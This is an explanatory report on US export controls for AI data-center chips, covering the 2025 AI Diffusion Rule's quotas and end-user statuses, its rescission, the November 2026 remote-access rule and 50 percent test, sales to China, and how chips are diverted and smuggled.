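The exception for small orders let a university or a bank buy up to 1,700 H100s a year without a license. The seller had to ship directly to the buyer, not through a distributor, and send BIS the buyer's written statement that it was still below the limit. BIS applied one limit per calendar year to all companies with the same ultimate parent, so a company couldn't get around it by buying through subsidiaries, but could by ordering in December and again in January.

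These orders didn't count toward the country quota. If ten companies in one country had each bought the maximum for three years, they would have imported 51,000 H100s, slightly more than the quota itself. BIS accepted this because so few chips in one place are of little use for training the largest models. Assuming that the chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed, 1,700 H100s would need

10^26 ÷ (1,700 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4) = 149 million seconds,

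or almost five years, for the training run at which BIS's controls on models began.

Companies that wanted more had to apply for a license. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for the country reached 790 million TPP, and would then refuse further applications. To keep companies from reserving chips they might never buy, it required a firm purchase order with each application and normally let the license expire after a year. Small firms could still use the small-order exception after the quota ran out.

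Every country had the same quota, whatever its size. Iceland could have received about one H100 for every eight inhabitants, and India one for every 28,000. The quota also applied to each country separately, even where a data center company would treat several countries as one market. Poland, Czechia, Slovakia and Hungary are all in the EU's single market, and together they could have received 200,000 H100s.

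BIS wrote that the quota would let companies in these countries develop all but the most advanced models. The quota was generous by the standards of early 2025, since a single company with all 50,000 H100s could have finished the training run in the example above in about two months. But BIS expected the leading companies to have moved on to much larger models by 2027, so the quota would have become more restrictive each year.

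The way BIS counted installed chips also left room for smuggling. A chip stopped counting toward a country's quota once it failed, was damaged or lost, or left the country through resale or relocation. This is fair to a buyer whose servers are destroyed in a fire, but if smugglers took 1,000 chips and the owner reported them lost, the country could have imported 1,000 more.

### What a government could get by signing

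A government in the middle group could have raised its country's quota to as much as double by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The State and Commerce Departments would have led the talks. Companies could also start the process, since an applicant that wanted more chips than the quota allowed was supposed to name the officials in its government whom BIS should contact.

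A government's signature doubled its country's quota, but this was a modest reward for a country with one large buyer. An Indian company that wanted 150,000 H100s couldn't get them this way, because even the doubled quota was only 100,000 for the whole country. It could get them if the company itself passed a security review, which didn't require any promise from its government on the quota.

BIS split its 2024 data center program into two statuses, one of which was national validated end user. The company that owned the chips had to apply, and if another company operated them, both needed approval. Applicants now also had to disclose any business with government or military organizations in embargoed countries.

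An approved company could have up to 40,000 H100s installed in a country at the beginning of 2025, 120,000 at the beginning of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. These limits were cumulative, covering everything installed under this status. BIS chose them to keep the company about 12 months behind the installations that BIS thought were needed to train the most advanced models.

Approved companies' chips didn't count toward the country quota, and BIS set no limit on the number of such companies. Two approved companies in Warsaw could together have installed 640,000 H100s by 2027, in addition to the 50,000 allowed under Poland's quota. The much-criticized quota therefore limited the chips that could go to companies without a security review, not the total computing power in a country. BIS said it wanted the quotas to encourage companies to seek a review.

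### A company with one million chips

A cloud company headquartered in the United States or an allied country could become a universal validated end user. This single approval let it build data centers anywhere except in embargoed countries, without applying in each one, as long as it met the security guidelines and told BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new site.

In return, it had to keep most of its computing power in the United States and the 18 allied countries. Suppose an American company owns one million H100s.

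| Place | Limit | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| United States | At least 50% | At least 500,000 |
| United States and allied countries together | At least 75% | At least 750,000 |
| All other countries together | At most 25% | At most 250,000 |
| Any one of these other countries | At most 7% | At most 70,000 |

The company could put 500,000 chips in the United States, a total of 250,000 in Germany and Japan, 70,000 each in India, Brazil and Malaysia, and the remaining 40,000 in Poland. To use its full allowance for countries outside the allied tier, it would have to place chips in at least four of them. A German company with the same number of chips could keep all of them in Europe, because it would have no minimum for the United States.

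If the American company wanted 100,000 chips in India, it would first have to grow:

100,000 ÷ 0.07 = 1.43 million chips in total.

For each additional chip a company placed in India, it needed about 13 elsewhere. The 50 percent rule resembled the UAE's matching investment, since a company needed one chip at home for every chip abroad. But the rule applied to American companies and required no money from foreign governments.

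BIS measured the shares in TPP, not in number of chips, so the company could place more chips abroad if it sent older ones. If half of the million chips were H100s and half were Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 7 percent of the total TPP would equal about 168,000 H100s or 44,000 Blackwell Ultras. The shares also covered only chips that the company and its affiliates owned, so an American company at its limit in India could have rented more computing power there from an Indian owner with its own approval.

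The universal status would have allowed many companies fewer chips in one country than the national status, which companies from allied countries could also apply for, with certain limitations. In 2027, the national status would have allowed 320,000 H100s in one country. A company would need about 4.6 million H100s worldwide to reach that number under the universal status's limit of 7 percent per country. The advantage of the universal status was mainly that a company could enter new countries quickly.

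### The case for exempting allies

BIS gave two criteria for the 18 countries. First, their governments had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, such as the theft or resale of chips. Second, their companies operated in an environment that would encourage them to use advanced AI for the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. This second criterion concerns what companies do with chips they are allowed to have.

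Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described a broader aim for the rule, which was to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, an article by the law firm Jenner & Block, similarly describes the goal as keeping most AI data centers in these countries.

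There was also a practical reason, since a worldwide license requirement could overwhelm BIS with applications from countries where it expects few problems. BIS estimated that the whole rule would add only 800 submissions, which would have been implausible if every purchase in Germany or Japan had needed a license.

"Allied" describes the list only loosely. It left out Poland and Portugal, which belong to NATO, but included Ireland, which is neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States. BIS could say that it was judging export controls and the AI industry rather than treaties, but the rule's preamble doesn't explain why Ireland met these criteria and Portugal didn't.

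A country's alliance with the United States also doesn't make its data centers secure. The certificate for allied buyers covered who would receive and use the chips but did not require guards, locks or network security. A Polish company could pass the full review and still be limited to 40,000 H100s in early 2025, while the operator of a poorly guarded data center near Frankfurt could buy as many as it liked. BIS conceded in the same document that some risk of theft or diversion remains even when the buyer is validated and located in an allied country with robust export controls.

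Enforcement is a better argument for the list of 18 countries, but a limited one. None of the five countries that BIS named in November 2026 as having a higher risk of diversion was on the list. German prosecutors can also investigate a company that lies in its certificate. But the criterion required only that a government had "implemented measures", so a government could meet it with a good law that few inspectors enforce.

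The problem was clearest in the European Union, where only ten of the 27 members were on the list. A German company that moved servers from Dresden to a Polish buyer in Wrocław would have needed BIS's permission, although there are no customs checks between the two cities. The United States would have relied on the German company's promise, and it could have accepted the same promise from the Polish company.

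Finally, the exemption was weaker against remote access than against smuggling, because knowing where a chip is reveals little about who uses it over a network. The certificate prohibited renting chips to outsiders to train models with 10^26 operations or more, but it didn't specifically prohibit renting them to a Chinese company to train a smaller model or run a finished one.

All this supports lighter treatment for countries that enforce export controls well, but not unlimited purchases without any security standard for the data center. BIS could have asked the largest allied buyers to meet the standards it had already written for validated end users. It could also have treated the EU as one territory, which would have removed the border problem but made the whole EU depend on its weakest enforcement agency.

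### Objections from industry and other governments

Chipmakers and the countries in the middle group strongly opposed the rule, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Nvidia and AMD argued that the limits could push some countries to buy AI technology from China. Microsoft president Brad Smith told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that the rule sent a message to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI.

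These companies could be right even though they wanted to sell more chips and computing services. Whether buyers would have switched depends on how many comparable chips Chinese manufacturers could export. The rule never limited a sale, so its history can't show whether they would have. Smith's point depends less on Chinese supply. A government planning data centers for the next decade might look for other suppliers simply because it can't predict American policy, even if the alternatives are worse for now.

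European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said EU countries should be able to buy advanced AI chips without limits. He called these countries "an economic opportunity for the U.S., not a security risk". According to ABC News, he also warned that the rule would harm diplomatic relations by giving dozens of countries "second-tier status". The Commission spoke for all 27 members, including the ten with nothing to gain from a change in the list.

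Officials defended the rule in January, before most of this criticism. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said they had taken into account allies' wish to share in the benefits of AI. BIS pointed to the exception for small orders and to the supply chain exception, which let factories and warehouses handle chips without using up anyone's quota. The rule also did not restrict access to AI models through applications and programming interfaces, so a bank in Jakarta could use the best American models without importing chips.

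This answer works for the bank, but not for a government that wants the computing power on its own soil and under its own law. BIS also didn't fully answer the complaint about predictability. It published limits for three years so that companies could plan, but it left the years after 2027 open, and data centers last considerably longer than three years.

After the change of administration, BIS itself called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", Jenner & Block report. The conflicting provisions for the Polish company in Berlin support this criticism. But much of the complexity came from attempts to spare harmless buyers, and a plain worldwide license requirement would have been more burdensome, though shorter.

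According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025), some industry leaders predicted that the rule would damage American competitiveness, while others praised its restrictions on the spread of advanced AI to adversaries.

### Comparison with the 2026 draft

Both designs would have required licenses worldwide, but they made different buyers pay the price.

| | AI Diffusion Rule | 2026 draft, according to the press |
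|---|---|---|
| Who is exempt | Buyers located and headquartered in allied countries, and small orders outside embargoed countries | Perhaps orders of up to 1,000 chips. No exempt country reported |
| What officials count | TPP by company, by country and as a share of a company's total | Chips or their equivalent in GB300s. The press accounts leave the method unclear |
| When a government enters | When its country wants more than the basic quota | When an order is large enough. The accounts disagree on the size |
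| What the United States asks in return | Security assurances | Security assurances and, for the largest orders, investment in US AI infrastructure. Reuters describes the two as alternatives at the top |

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the French company from the earlier example, which wants 250,000 GB300s in Portugal, would have needed the national status, which would have allowed only about 84,000 of them even in 2027. With the universal status, it would have needed 3.6 million GB300s worldwide to put 250,000 in Portugal. But it could have built the whole data center in France with no license and no quota. The 2026 draft gave France no such exemption, but either country could have obtained the full number if its government met Washington's conditions.

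The January 2025 rule was easier on allies than the later draft and harder on everyone else. The draft gave middle-group countries with money or good relations a way to get the largest installations. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes the required investment as an obligation of the company operating the chips. If so, a rich operator in Portugal could have obtained permission under the draft by investing, which the 2025 rule did not allow.

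### From non-enforcement to formal rescission

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced the end of the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). The press release could not itself repeal the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) explains that BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule and promised to publish a formal rescission later.

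The rule therefore stayed in the EAR for another year and a half. In late July 2025, CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) still listed the 18 allied countries, but it named none under the heading for countries whose governments had given assurances. By then BIS wasn't applying the quota, so no government had a reason to negotiate for a larger share of it.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, to determine whether the press release was itself a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Agencies generally have to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect.

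The AI Diffusion Rule had moved an older license requirement for data-center chips to another section of the EAR and merged it with the new worldwide requirement. If BIS no longer enforced the worldwide requirement, exporters could wonder whether the older one still applied. In June 2026 BIS affirmed that it was still enforcing the older requirement, which dates from 2023 and concerns embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*.

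The 2026 draft was also meant to rescind parts of the old rule and might have prevented this confusion. It was withdrawn in March, so the old text stayed in place for eight more months.

BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) confirms that the worldwide licensing framework has ended. BIS wrote that the old rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA. This is true of the quotas and the validated end user provisions, but not of the worldwide license requirement as it applied to the UAE. Instead of the tiers, sellers now face license requirements for about 40 countries and the five that BIS added in November, by Legal 500's count. They also face restrictions on particular customers and on remote access.

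## Which countries and customers need a license now

Since November 19, 2026, sellers of AI chips no longer face country tiers and quotas, but they have to find out more about who will use the chips. An order can need a license because of the country where the chips will run, the company that owns the buyer, or the customers who will rent the computing power, so sellers have to check all three.

### The country where the chips will run

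Most of the country list dates from October 2023 and covers country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except partners that are also in A:5 or A:6. The 2023 rule added countries such as Vietnam, Egypt and Oman, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The November 2026 rule returned to this list, kept the separate treatment of the UAE, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

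The four Southeast Asian countries had become some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, far out of proportion to the size of their economies. National Law Review attributes this to Chinese companies, which could no longer buy the best chips and turned to neighboring countries where they could rent them. Smugglers probably also took some of the chips to China.

BIS judges license applications by a different standard for each kind of destination. The table combines the policies described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's alert, and National Law Review.

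| Destination of data-center chips | Review of applications |
|---|---|
| D:1 and D:4 countries outside D:5, such as Saudi Arabia, and the UAE | Presumption of approval |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Case by case. BIS considers US national security and foreign policy, the country's export controls and its cooperation on enforcement |
| China and Macau, for chips up to about the level of the H200 | Case by case, with extra conditions |
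| China and Macau for stronger chips, and the other D:5 countries | Presumption of denial |

Under the written rules, a Saudi company has a better chance of getting a license than a Singaporean one. BIS adopted the presumption of approval in 2023 and left it in place, but it wrote the policy for the five countries later, after years of reports about rented and smuggled chips. The difference may reflect when BIS wrote each policy more than how much it trusts each country.

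The license requirement for the five countries applies to orders of any size. A university in Jakarta needs a license for even a single server with eight H100s, unless one of the few remaining license exceptions applies. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, it could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license, so the November rule is stricter for small buyers in these countries. The November rule also covers transfers within a country, so a Malaysian company needs a license to sell its used servers to another buyer in Malaysia.

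The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Commerce Secretary can therefore add a country without consulting the State Department. The power to add countries makes it easier to respond when smugglers shift to new ones. If chips began to disappear in the Philippines, for example, BIS could require licenses there without going back to a worldwide rule. But a company in any unlisted country may face a new license requirement after it signs a contract and before its servers arrive.

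In the five countries, only American companies are exempt, and only if their suppliers file monthly reports. A French company that builds a data center in Johor needs a license for chips it could import into France without one.

It isn't entirely clear which party has to be American. BIS's summary refers to chips destined for companies with headquarters in the United States, while A&O Shearman refers to "ultimate consignees or end users". Suppose a Malaysian company buys 10,000 GPUs and rents all of them to Microsoft. If an American end user is enough, and Microsoft counts as one, the supplier needs no license. But the EAR define an end user as someone who receives the goods, and Microsoft never receives the GPUs. A careful supplier would ask BIS first, especially since the Malaysian company would still own the GPUs after Microsoft's lease ended.

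### The company behind the buyer

Companies from China and other D:5 countries need a license wherever they install the chips, a requirement BIS reaffirmed in guidance dated May 31, 2026.

For licensing, a company's nationality depends on where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, not where it is registered. A company registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Beijing counts as Chinese. A German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai does not, but chips sent there still need a license because of the destination.

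A company is harder to classify when its owner is a person rather than a parent company. Suppose a Chinese businessman personally owns a cloud company with headquarters in Singapore. The company seems to pass the test because it has no parent company in China, but it may still count as Chinese. Under the November rule, data centers are expected to find out whether people in China own or control their customers, directly or indirectly. BIS wants to keep companies from escaping the rule by restructuring or by spinning off a foreign business. Holland & Knight conclude that BIS now appears to interpret "ultimate parent" broadly enough to include control as well as ownership, which could cover the Singaporean company. Neither a supplier nor Singapore's government can settle this from the company's address.

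The D:5 list follows US arms embargoes and wasn't made for AI. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the State Department decides which countries are embargoed. BIS then copies the changes into its own list. The State Department removed Cambodia in November 2025, and BIS followed on February 3, 2026, with its *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026). Katten's D:5 list still includes Cambodia, so it is out of date. Lifting the arms embargo thus also determined whether a Cambodian company may rent thousands of GPUs in Germany.

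The November rule also covers companies that design their own chips and have a foreign factory make them. Factories must presume that certain advanced chips are data-center chips. For designers from D:1, D:4, D:5 and the five added countries, BIS removed two of the several ways to rebut this presumption. A Malaysian firm that wants to avoid the license requirement by designing its own processor will therefore generally need BIS to approve or authorize it as a designer.

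### Customers who use the chips over a network

The largest change concerns rented computing power. Under the new section 744.24 of the EAR, a supplier needs a license if it knows the chips are going to a data center anywhere outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in question. No license exceptions apply unless BIS says otherwise, and BIS reviews applications case by case.

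The limit is low. National Law Review calculates that a data center exceeds it with 758 H100s, 574 of AMD's MI325X or 223 of Nvidia's B300. The last number assumes a TPP of 54,000 per GPU. The version of the same chip in Nvidia's GB300 racks has a TPP of 60,000, so 201 of those are enough. The difference matters for a customer that rents three racks with 72 GPUs each:

216 × 54,000 = 11.7 million

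216 × 60,000 = 13.0 million.

The three racks stay under the limit with the lower figure but need a license with the higher one. WilmerHale points out that the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a company more than twice the computing power of a small order each year. In May 2025, BIS advised suppliers to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. The 200 GPUs allowed under the new limit draw less than 0.3 megawatts.

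TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer uses them. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 GB300 GPUs for one weekend exceeds the limit five times over, though it uses only 48,000 GPU-hours. One that rents 200 for a year uses about 1.75 million and stays within the limit. BIS could have set a limit in GPU-hours, which would be closer to measuring the computing needed to train a model. But a limit on speed is easier to check, because the operator only has to know how many chips it has assigned to a customer.

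The limit applies to each data center and seems to cover all customers from D:5 countries together, so three Chinese companies with 80 GPUs each in one data center would exceed it. But one Chinese company could rent 150 GPUs from each of 100 unrelated data centers, 15,000 in total, without exceeding it. BIS tried to prevent this by counting linked data centers as one, even if the link is only digital. In this case, however, the customer would connect the sites, and the operators might not know about each other. Networks between data centers are also slower than the connections inside one, so the 15,000 GPUs would be less useful for training a large model than if they were in one building.

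If a data center is over the limit, section 744.24 as worded requires a license for any covered chip that the supplier knows is going there, not just the chips its Chinese customers use. An operator with 10,000 GPUs that rents 300 to a Chinese company would need a license for its next delivery even if all the new chips were for local hospitals. The operator can avoid this by giving up the Chinese customer or moving that customer to a separate site. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to these customers from the rest.

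Customers can also count toward the limit because of the companies they work with. According to Holland & Knight, BIS includes customers that train models for a company from a D:5 country, take part in the training or provide models to such a company. Training a model to order for a Chinese client clearly qualifies, but providing models could cover much more. For example, a French AI company might rent 5,000 GPUs in Sweden and offer the same chatbot to customers in 60 countries, one of them a Chinese bank. If serving that bank counts as providing a model, the Swedish data center is over the limit. BIS probably didn't mean to include every subscription, but companies will want to know how many of the 5,000 GPUs count.

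BIS's text refers only to where an entity's headquarters or ultimate parent is, so the rule probably doesn't cover the German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai when they use GPUs in Frankfurt. Jones Day describes the rule as also covering entities located in China, which would include those engineers.

There is one exception, for what BIS calls commercial recommender systems, which only rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. A Chinese video company could use 10,000 GPUs in Malaysia to recommend videos, provided the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software, and the computing power must be used exclusively for recommendations. The company would therefore lose the exception if it used the same GPUs at night to train a video generator. Someone inspecting the building couldn't detect this training,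 since the GPUs are the same. The exception may become harder to use as shops add automatically written product summaries to their recommendations.

The rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States. According to National Law Review, section 744.24 doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting 10,000 GPUs in Virginia, because chips there haven't been exported. The rule could therefore push some Chinese customers from Malaysia to American data centers, unless the United States restricts those rentals in some other way. American officials can at least question an operator in Virginia and seize its records without another government's help.

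### The 50 percent test

BIS also announced that many existing rentals had needed a license all along. The October 2023 rule restricts chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. Most companies understood this to mean chips that such an entity buys or receives. BIS now says the phrase also covers a data center where the entity is a remote user with more than 50 percent of the computing power.

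The 50 percent test has no minimum amount, while the new limit does not depend on the size of the data center.

| Data center | Used by one Chinese company | Over the new limit of 12 million TPP | Over 50 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s | 300 H100s | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 2,000 H100s | Yes | No |
| 250,000 GB300 GPUs | 150,000 GB300 GPUs | Yes | Yes |

License applications for chips stronger than the H200 face a presumption of denial if the chips are for a Chinese company outside China. On BIS's reading, this probably includes chips used mainly by a Chinese company. An operator with such chips is therefore better off exceeding only the new limit, for which BIS reviews applications case by case. As a result, the 50 percent test can favor larger data centers. If a Chinese company uses 60,000 of an operator's 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, the operator can install another 25,000 for other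 customers, lowering the Chinese share to 48 percent without reducing the Chinese company's computing power.

The exception for recommender systems may not help here either, because it belongs to section 744.24 and the 50 percent test comes from section 744.23. A Chinese retailer that fills most of a data center with recommendation software could be exempt from the new requirement but still subject to the old one.

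BIS told companies that violated the older requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", and National Law Review accuses it of applying a new prohibition retroactively. Their criticism is convincing, at least for the percentage. The phrase "for an entity" contains no number, so a company couldn't have known in 2024 that 49 percent was allowed and 51 percent wasn't. BIS has a better case where a Chinese company paid for the chips and put the order in someone else's name, because it is natural to say that those chips were "for" the Chinese company.

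### Whether BIS can regulate rented computing power

BIS wrote in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and it repeated this in 2014. US export controls therefore didn't bar data centers from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The November rule narrows BIS's earlier position but doesn't entirely reverse it, according to the alert.

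The reasoning behind the old position was that a cloud company ships nothing to its customer. The customer sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. BIS still follows this reasoning. It licenses the chip rather than the service, and forbids using the chip to provide the service.

BIS's authority to intervene is strongest when a supplier is about to ship chips to a data center and knows that a Chinese company will rent them. The shipment is an export in the ordinary sense, and BIS has long restricted exports because of what the buyer intends to do with the goods.

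The argument is weaker if the chips are already installed and a Chinese customer arrives a year later. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", which requires permission even if the data center's owner or operator had no part in the original import. The EAR's definition of such a transfer includes a change in end use within the same foreign country, but here the chips haven't moved and their owner is the same. If taking on a new customer counts as a transfer, BIS can supervise a foreign data center's customers for as long as the chips last.

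BIS's legal case is weakest for rentals that began before the rule. It requires operators to get a license to continue them, although neither the chips nor their use has changed. WilmerHale notes that BIS doesn't identify which prohibition in the EAR these licenses would lift. The stated penalty for operators without a license is "future export restrictions", which BIS could impose on new chips without having to prove that the old rentals were illegal. That threat may be enough to make operators comply, because a data center that can't buy new chips will soon lose customers.

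The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict access to controlled chips through cloud services. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li (2026) in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, published by the technology newspaper DIGITIMES Asia. WilmerHale reported that the bill had not become law by November 18. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless the Senate passes it and the president signs it.

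Opponents of the rule can ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had the power. This is awkward for BIS but doesn't prove that it lacks the power, since an agency may want Congress to confirm an authority that it expects companies to challenge. The bill would also have covered remote access itself, perhaps including access to chips in the United States, which the rule can't reach.

Some officials also seem to have had doubts about the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Agencies seldom credit their own regulations to others, and WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement about whether to issue the rule at all. The disagreement could have been about the law, the effect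 on sales or relations with China.

### What Chinese companies can buy at home

By the time the United States was restricting which chips Chinese companies could rent abroad, it had already begun to let them buy more chips for use in China. The January 2026 rule opened case-by-case review of license applications for chips like Nvidia's H200. AMD's MI325X, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 20,919, is just under the rule's limit of 21,000, while Nvidia's B200, at 36,000, is well over it.

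The conditions mainly protect American customers. Besides the limit on the number of chips relative to American sales, the applicant must certify that making chips for China won't use factory capacity needed for American customers' chips, according to the Federal Register. On the day the remote access rule came out, President Trump defended sales of less advanced chips, saying "Selling the other chips is a good thing, not a bad thing," according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

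This policy is hard to reconcile with the stricter terms for partners. A Malaysian bank that wants H200s now faces the same basic standard of case-by-case review as a company in Shanghai. CNAS's estimate of almost 900,000 H200s for China comes to about 14 billion TPP. The withdrawn 2026 draft's strictest requirements for allied buyers would have applied at 200,000 GB300s, or 12 billion TPP. The comparison is inexact because the figure for China covers all buyers, while the threshold in Bloomberg's account applied to a single company in one country. Still, the US government was considering asking allies for investments and security commitments in the same months that it opened sales to China, which the controls were meant to restrain.

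Malaysia is better off than China in other ways. Its companies can apply for Blackwell chips, which BIS presumes it will deny to China, and their H200s don't have to pass through an American laboratory for testing.

The January rule kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' facilities in other countries, but A&O Shearman's summary of the current policy includes companies with Chinese headquarters in the case-by-case review of certain weaker chips. A Chinese company that wants 5,000 H200s would then face the same standard whether it bought them for a site in Shanghai or rented them as the main user of a data center in Malaysia. Yet the United States has more control in Malaysia, where the operator can cut off the customer and American officials may be able to visit, than in Shanghai, where it has none once the chips arrive.

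BIS could answer that a sale to Shanghai is capped and certified, whereas a Malaysian operator could quietly replace the H200s with Blackwells. That is a reason not to make renting easier than buying, though BIS could also address this by limiting which chips Chinese companies may rent.

### Promoting American technology to partners

The United States also tries to get partners to buy American AI. In March 2026, the Commerce Department began inviting consortia to take part in the American AI Exports Program, under which the government can use diplomacy and financing to help selected companies sell their AI packages abroad. The companies still have to comply with export controls, so a package for Indonesia may need a license even though another part of the Commerce Department is promoting it.

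Pax Silica is a group of countries that the State Department brought together in December 2025 to secure the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centers. Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom took part from the beginning. Eleven months later, BIS put Singapore on its list of five countries with a higher risk of diversion. Membership in Pax Silica doesn't change a country's position in the EAR or its license requirements.

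The promotion and the controls both favor American companies that own and run the chips abroad. In Malaysia, an American cloud company can bring in GPUs without a license and rent them to a Malaysian bank, but the bank needs a license to buy the same GPUs itself. This may satisfy a government that wants its companies to have computing power, but it will be less welcome to one that wants them to own it.

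### Four buyers of 250,000 chips

Suppose four companies each order 250,000 GB300 GPUs, totaling 15 billion TPP per order. One of them, a German company, has a Chinese customer that wants to rent 100,000 of its GPUs. The other three have no customers from D:5 countries.

| Buyer and location | Country test | Company test | Remote access test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British company in the United Kingdom | Passed | Passed | Passed | No license |
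| Malaysian company in Malaysia | License | Passed | Passed | License, reviewed case by case |
| US cloud company in Malaysia | Exempt if the supplier reports | Passed | Passed | No license |
| German data center in Germany with a Chinese customer | Passed | Passed, because the customer uses only 40 percent | 6 billion TPP, 500 times the limit | License, reviewed case by case |

The British company can get its chips without a US license, and the British government doesn't have to promise anything. The supplier must ask for information about the data center's customers. Like the French company in Portugal, the British company needs a license if it later rents more than about 200 GPUs to Chinese customers.

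The Malaysian company's prospects depend partly on Malaysia's export controls and cooperation with BIS, neither of which the company can improve. It could instead rent computing power from an American cloud company that buys the GPUs and installs them in Malaysia. It would not own the GPUs and would depend on the American company's prices, but it would not have to wait for BIS.

The American cloud company does not need a license for Malaysia, but the limit on remote access still applies because section 744.24 makes no exception for American operators. The company can rent all 250,000 GPUs to Malaysian, Japanese and American customers. To rent to ByteDance for anything but recommendations, it must stay within 200 GPUs or get a license.

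The German data center belongs to a German company and is in a close partner country, but it needs a license because of one customer. As the rule is worded, the license requirement covers the whole order, including the 150,000 GPUs that the Chinese company won't use. If the Chinese company used 130,000 GPUs instead of 100,000, it would be the main user, with 52 percent, and the application would probably face a presumption of denial. If the GPUs were already installed when the Chinese company first asked to use them, the German company itself would have to apply for the license. The German government has no formal role in any of these cases.

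Ordering 250,000 chips does not by itself trigger a license requirement for any of the four. The Malaysian company would need a license for a single GPU, and the German company would need one if it had only 201 and rented them all to its Chinese customer. In a case-by-case review, though, officials may look harder at 250,000 GPUs than at 25 and could ask the host government for assurances before approving the larger order. BIS can also tell a supplier by letter that a particular sale needs a license if it sees an unacceptable risk that a data center will serve restricted customers. It could do this for an unusually large order to an otherwise exempt country, but it would have to cite a risk from the data center's customers, not just the order's size.

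## Finding diverted chips and checking installed ones

A license records where chips should go and who should use them, but it can't prevent someone from moving them afterward. In 2024 a supplier could send H100s from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur without a license, and a freight company could take them on to China within days. Malaysia is now on the license list, so officials see the buyer's name before the chips ship, but they still have to find out where the chips are a year later.

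### How chips reach a forbidden buyer

Most known schemes begin with a sale that looks legal. A broker with customers in China asks a company in a third country to order servers as if for its own data center. The company tells the seller that it is the end user, receives the servers and hands them to a freight forwarder, who repacks them for shipment to China. Because the company may also run a real data center, the seller learns little by checking that the data center exists.

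Other buyers are shell companies. Prosecutors in Florida allege that one group bought GPUs through Janford Realtor, a company that never took part in a real estate transaction (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025).

Chips can also be diverted after an honest sale. A data center may replace its servers after three years and sell the old ones to a dealer, or it may go bankrupt. Nobody lied to the original seller in these cases, so better checks before the sale would not have helped.

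Sometimes the first sale is domestic. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips on to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A seller that believes it is supplying a customer in the United States has no reason to ask about users in Southeast Asia.

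The trade is fairly open inside China, where selling these chips is legal. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, puts resale prices at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. On a $280,000 server, the markup would be $140,000 to $280,000, enough to pay for extensive false paperwork.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

In October 2023, CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring only hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. Less than two years later, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimated that about 140,000 were smuggled in during 2024, and argued that smuggling was large enough to undermine the controls significantly.

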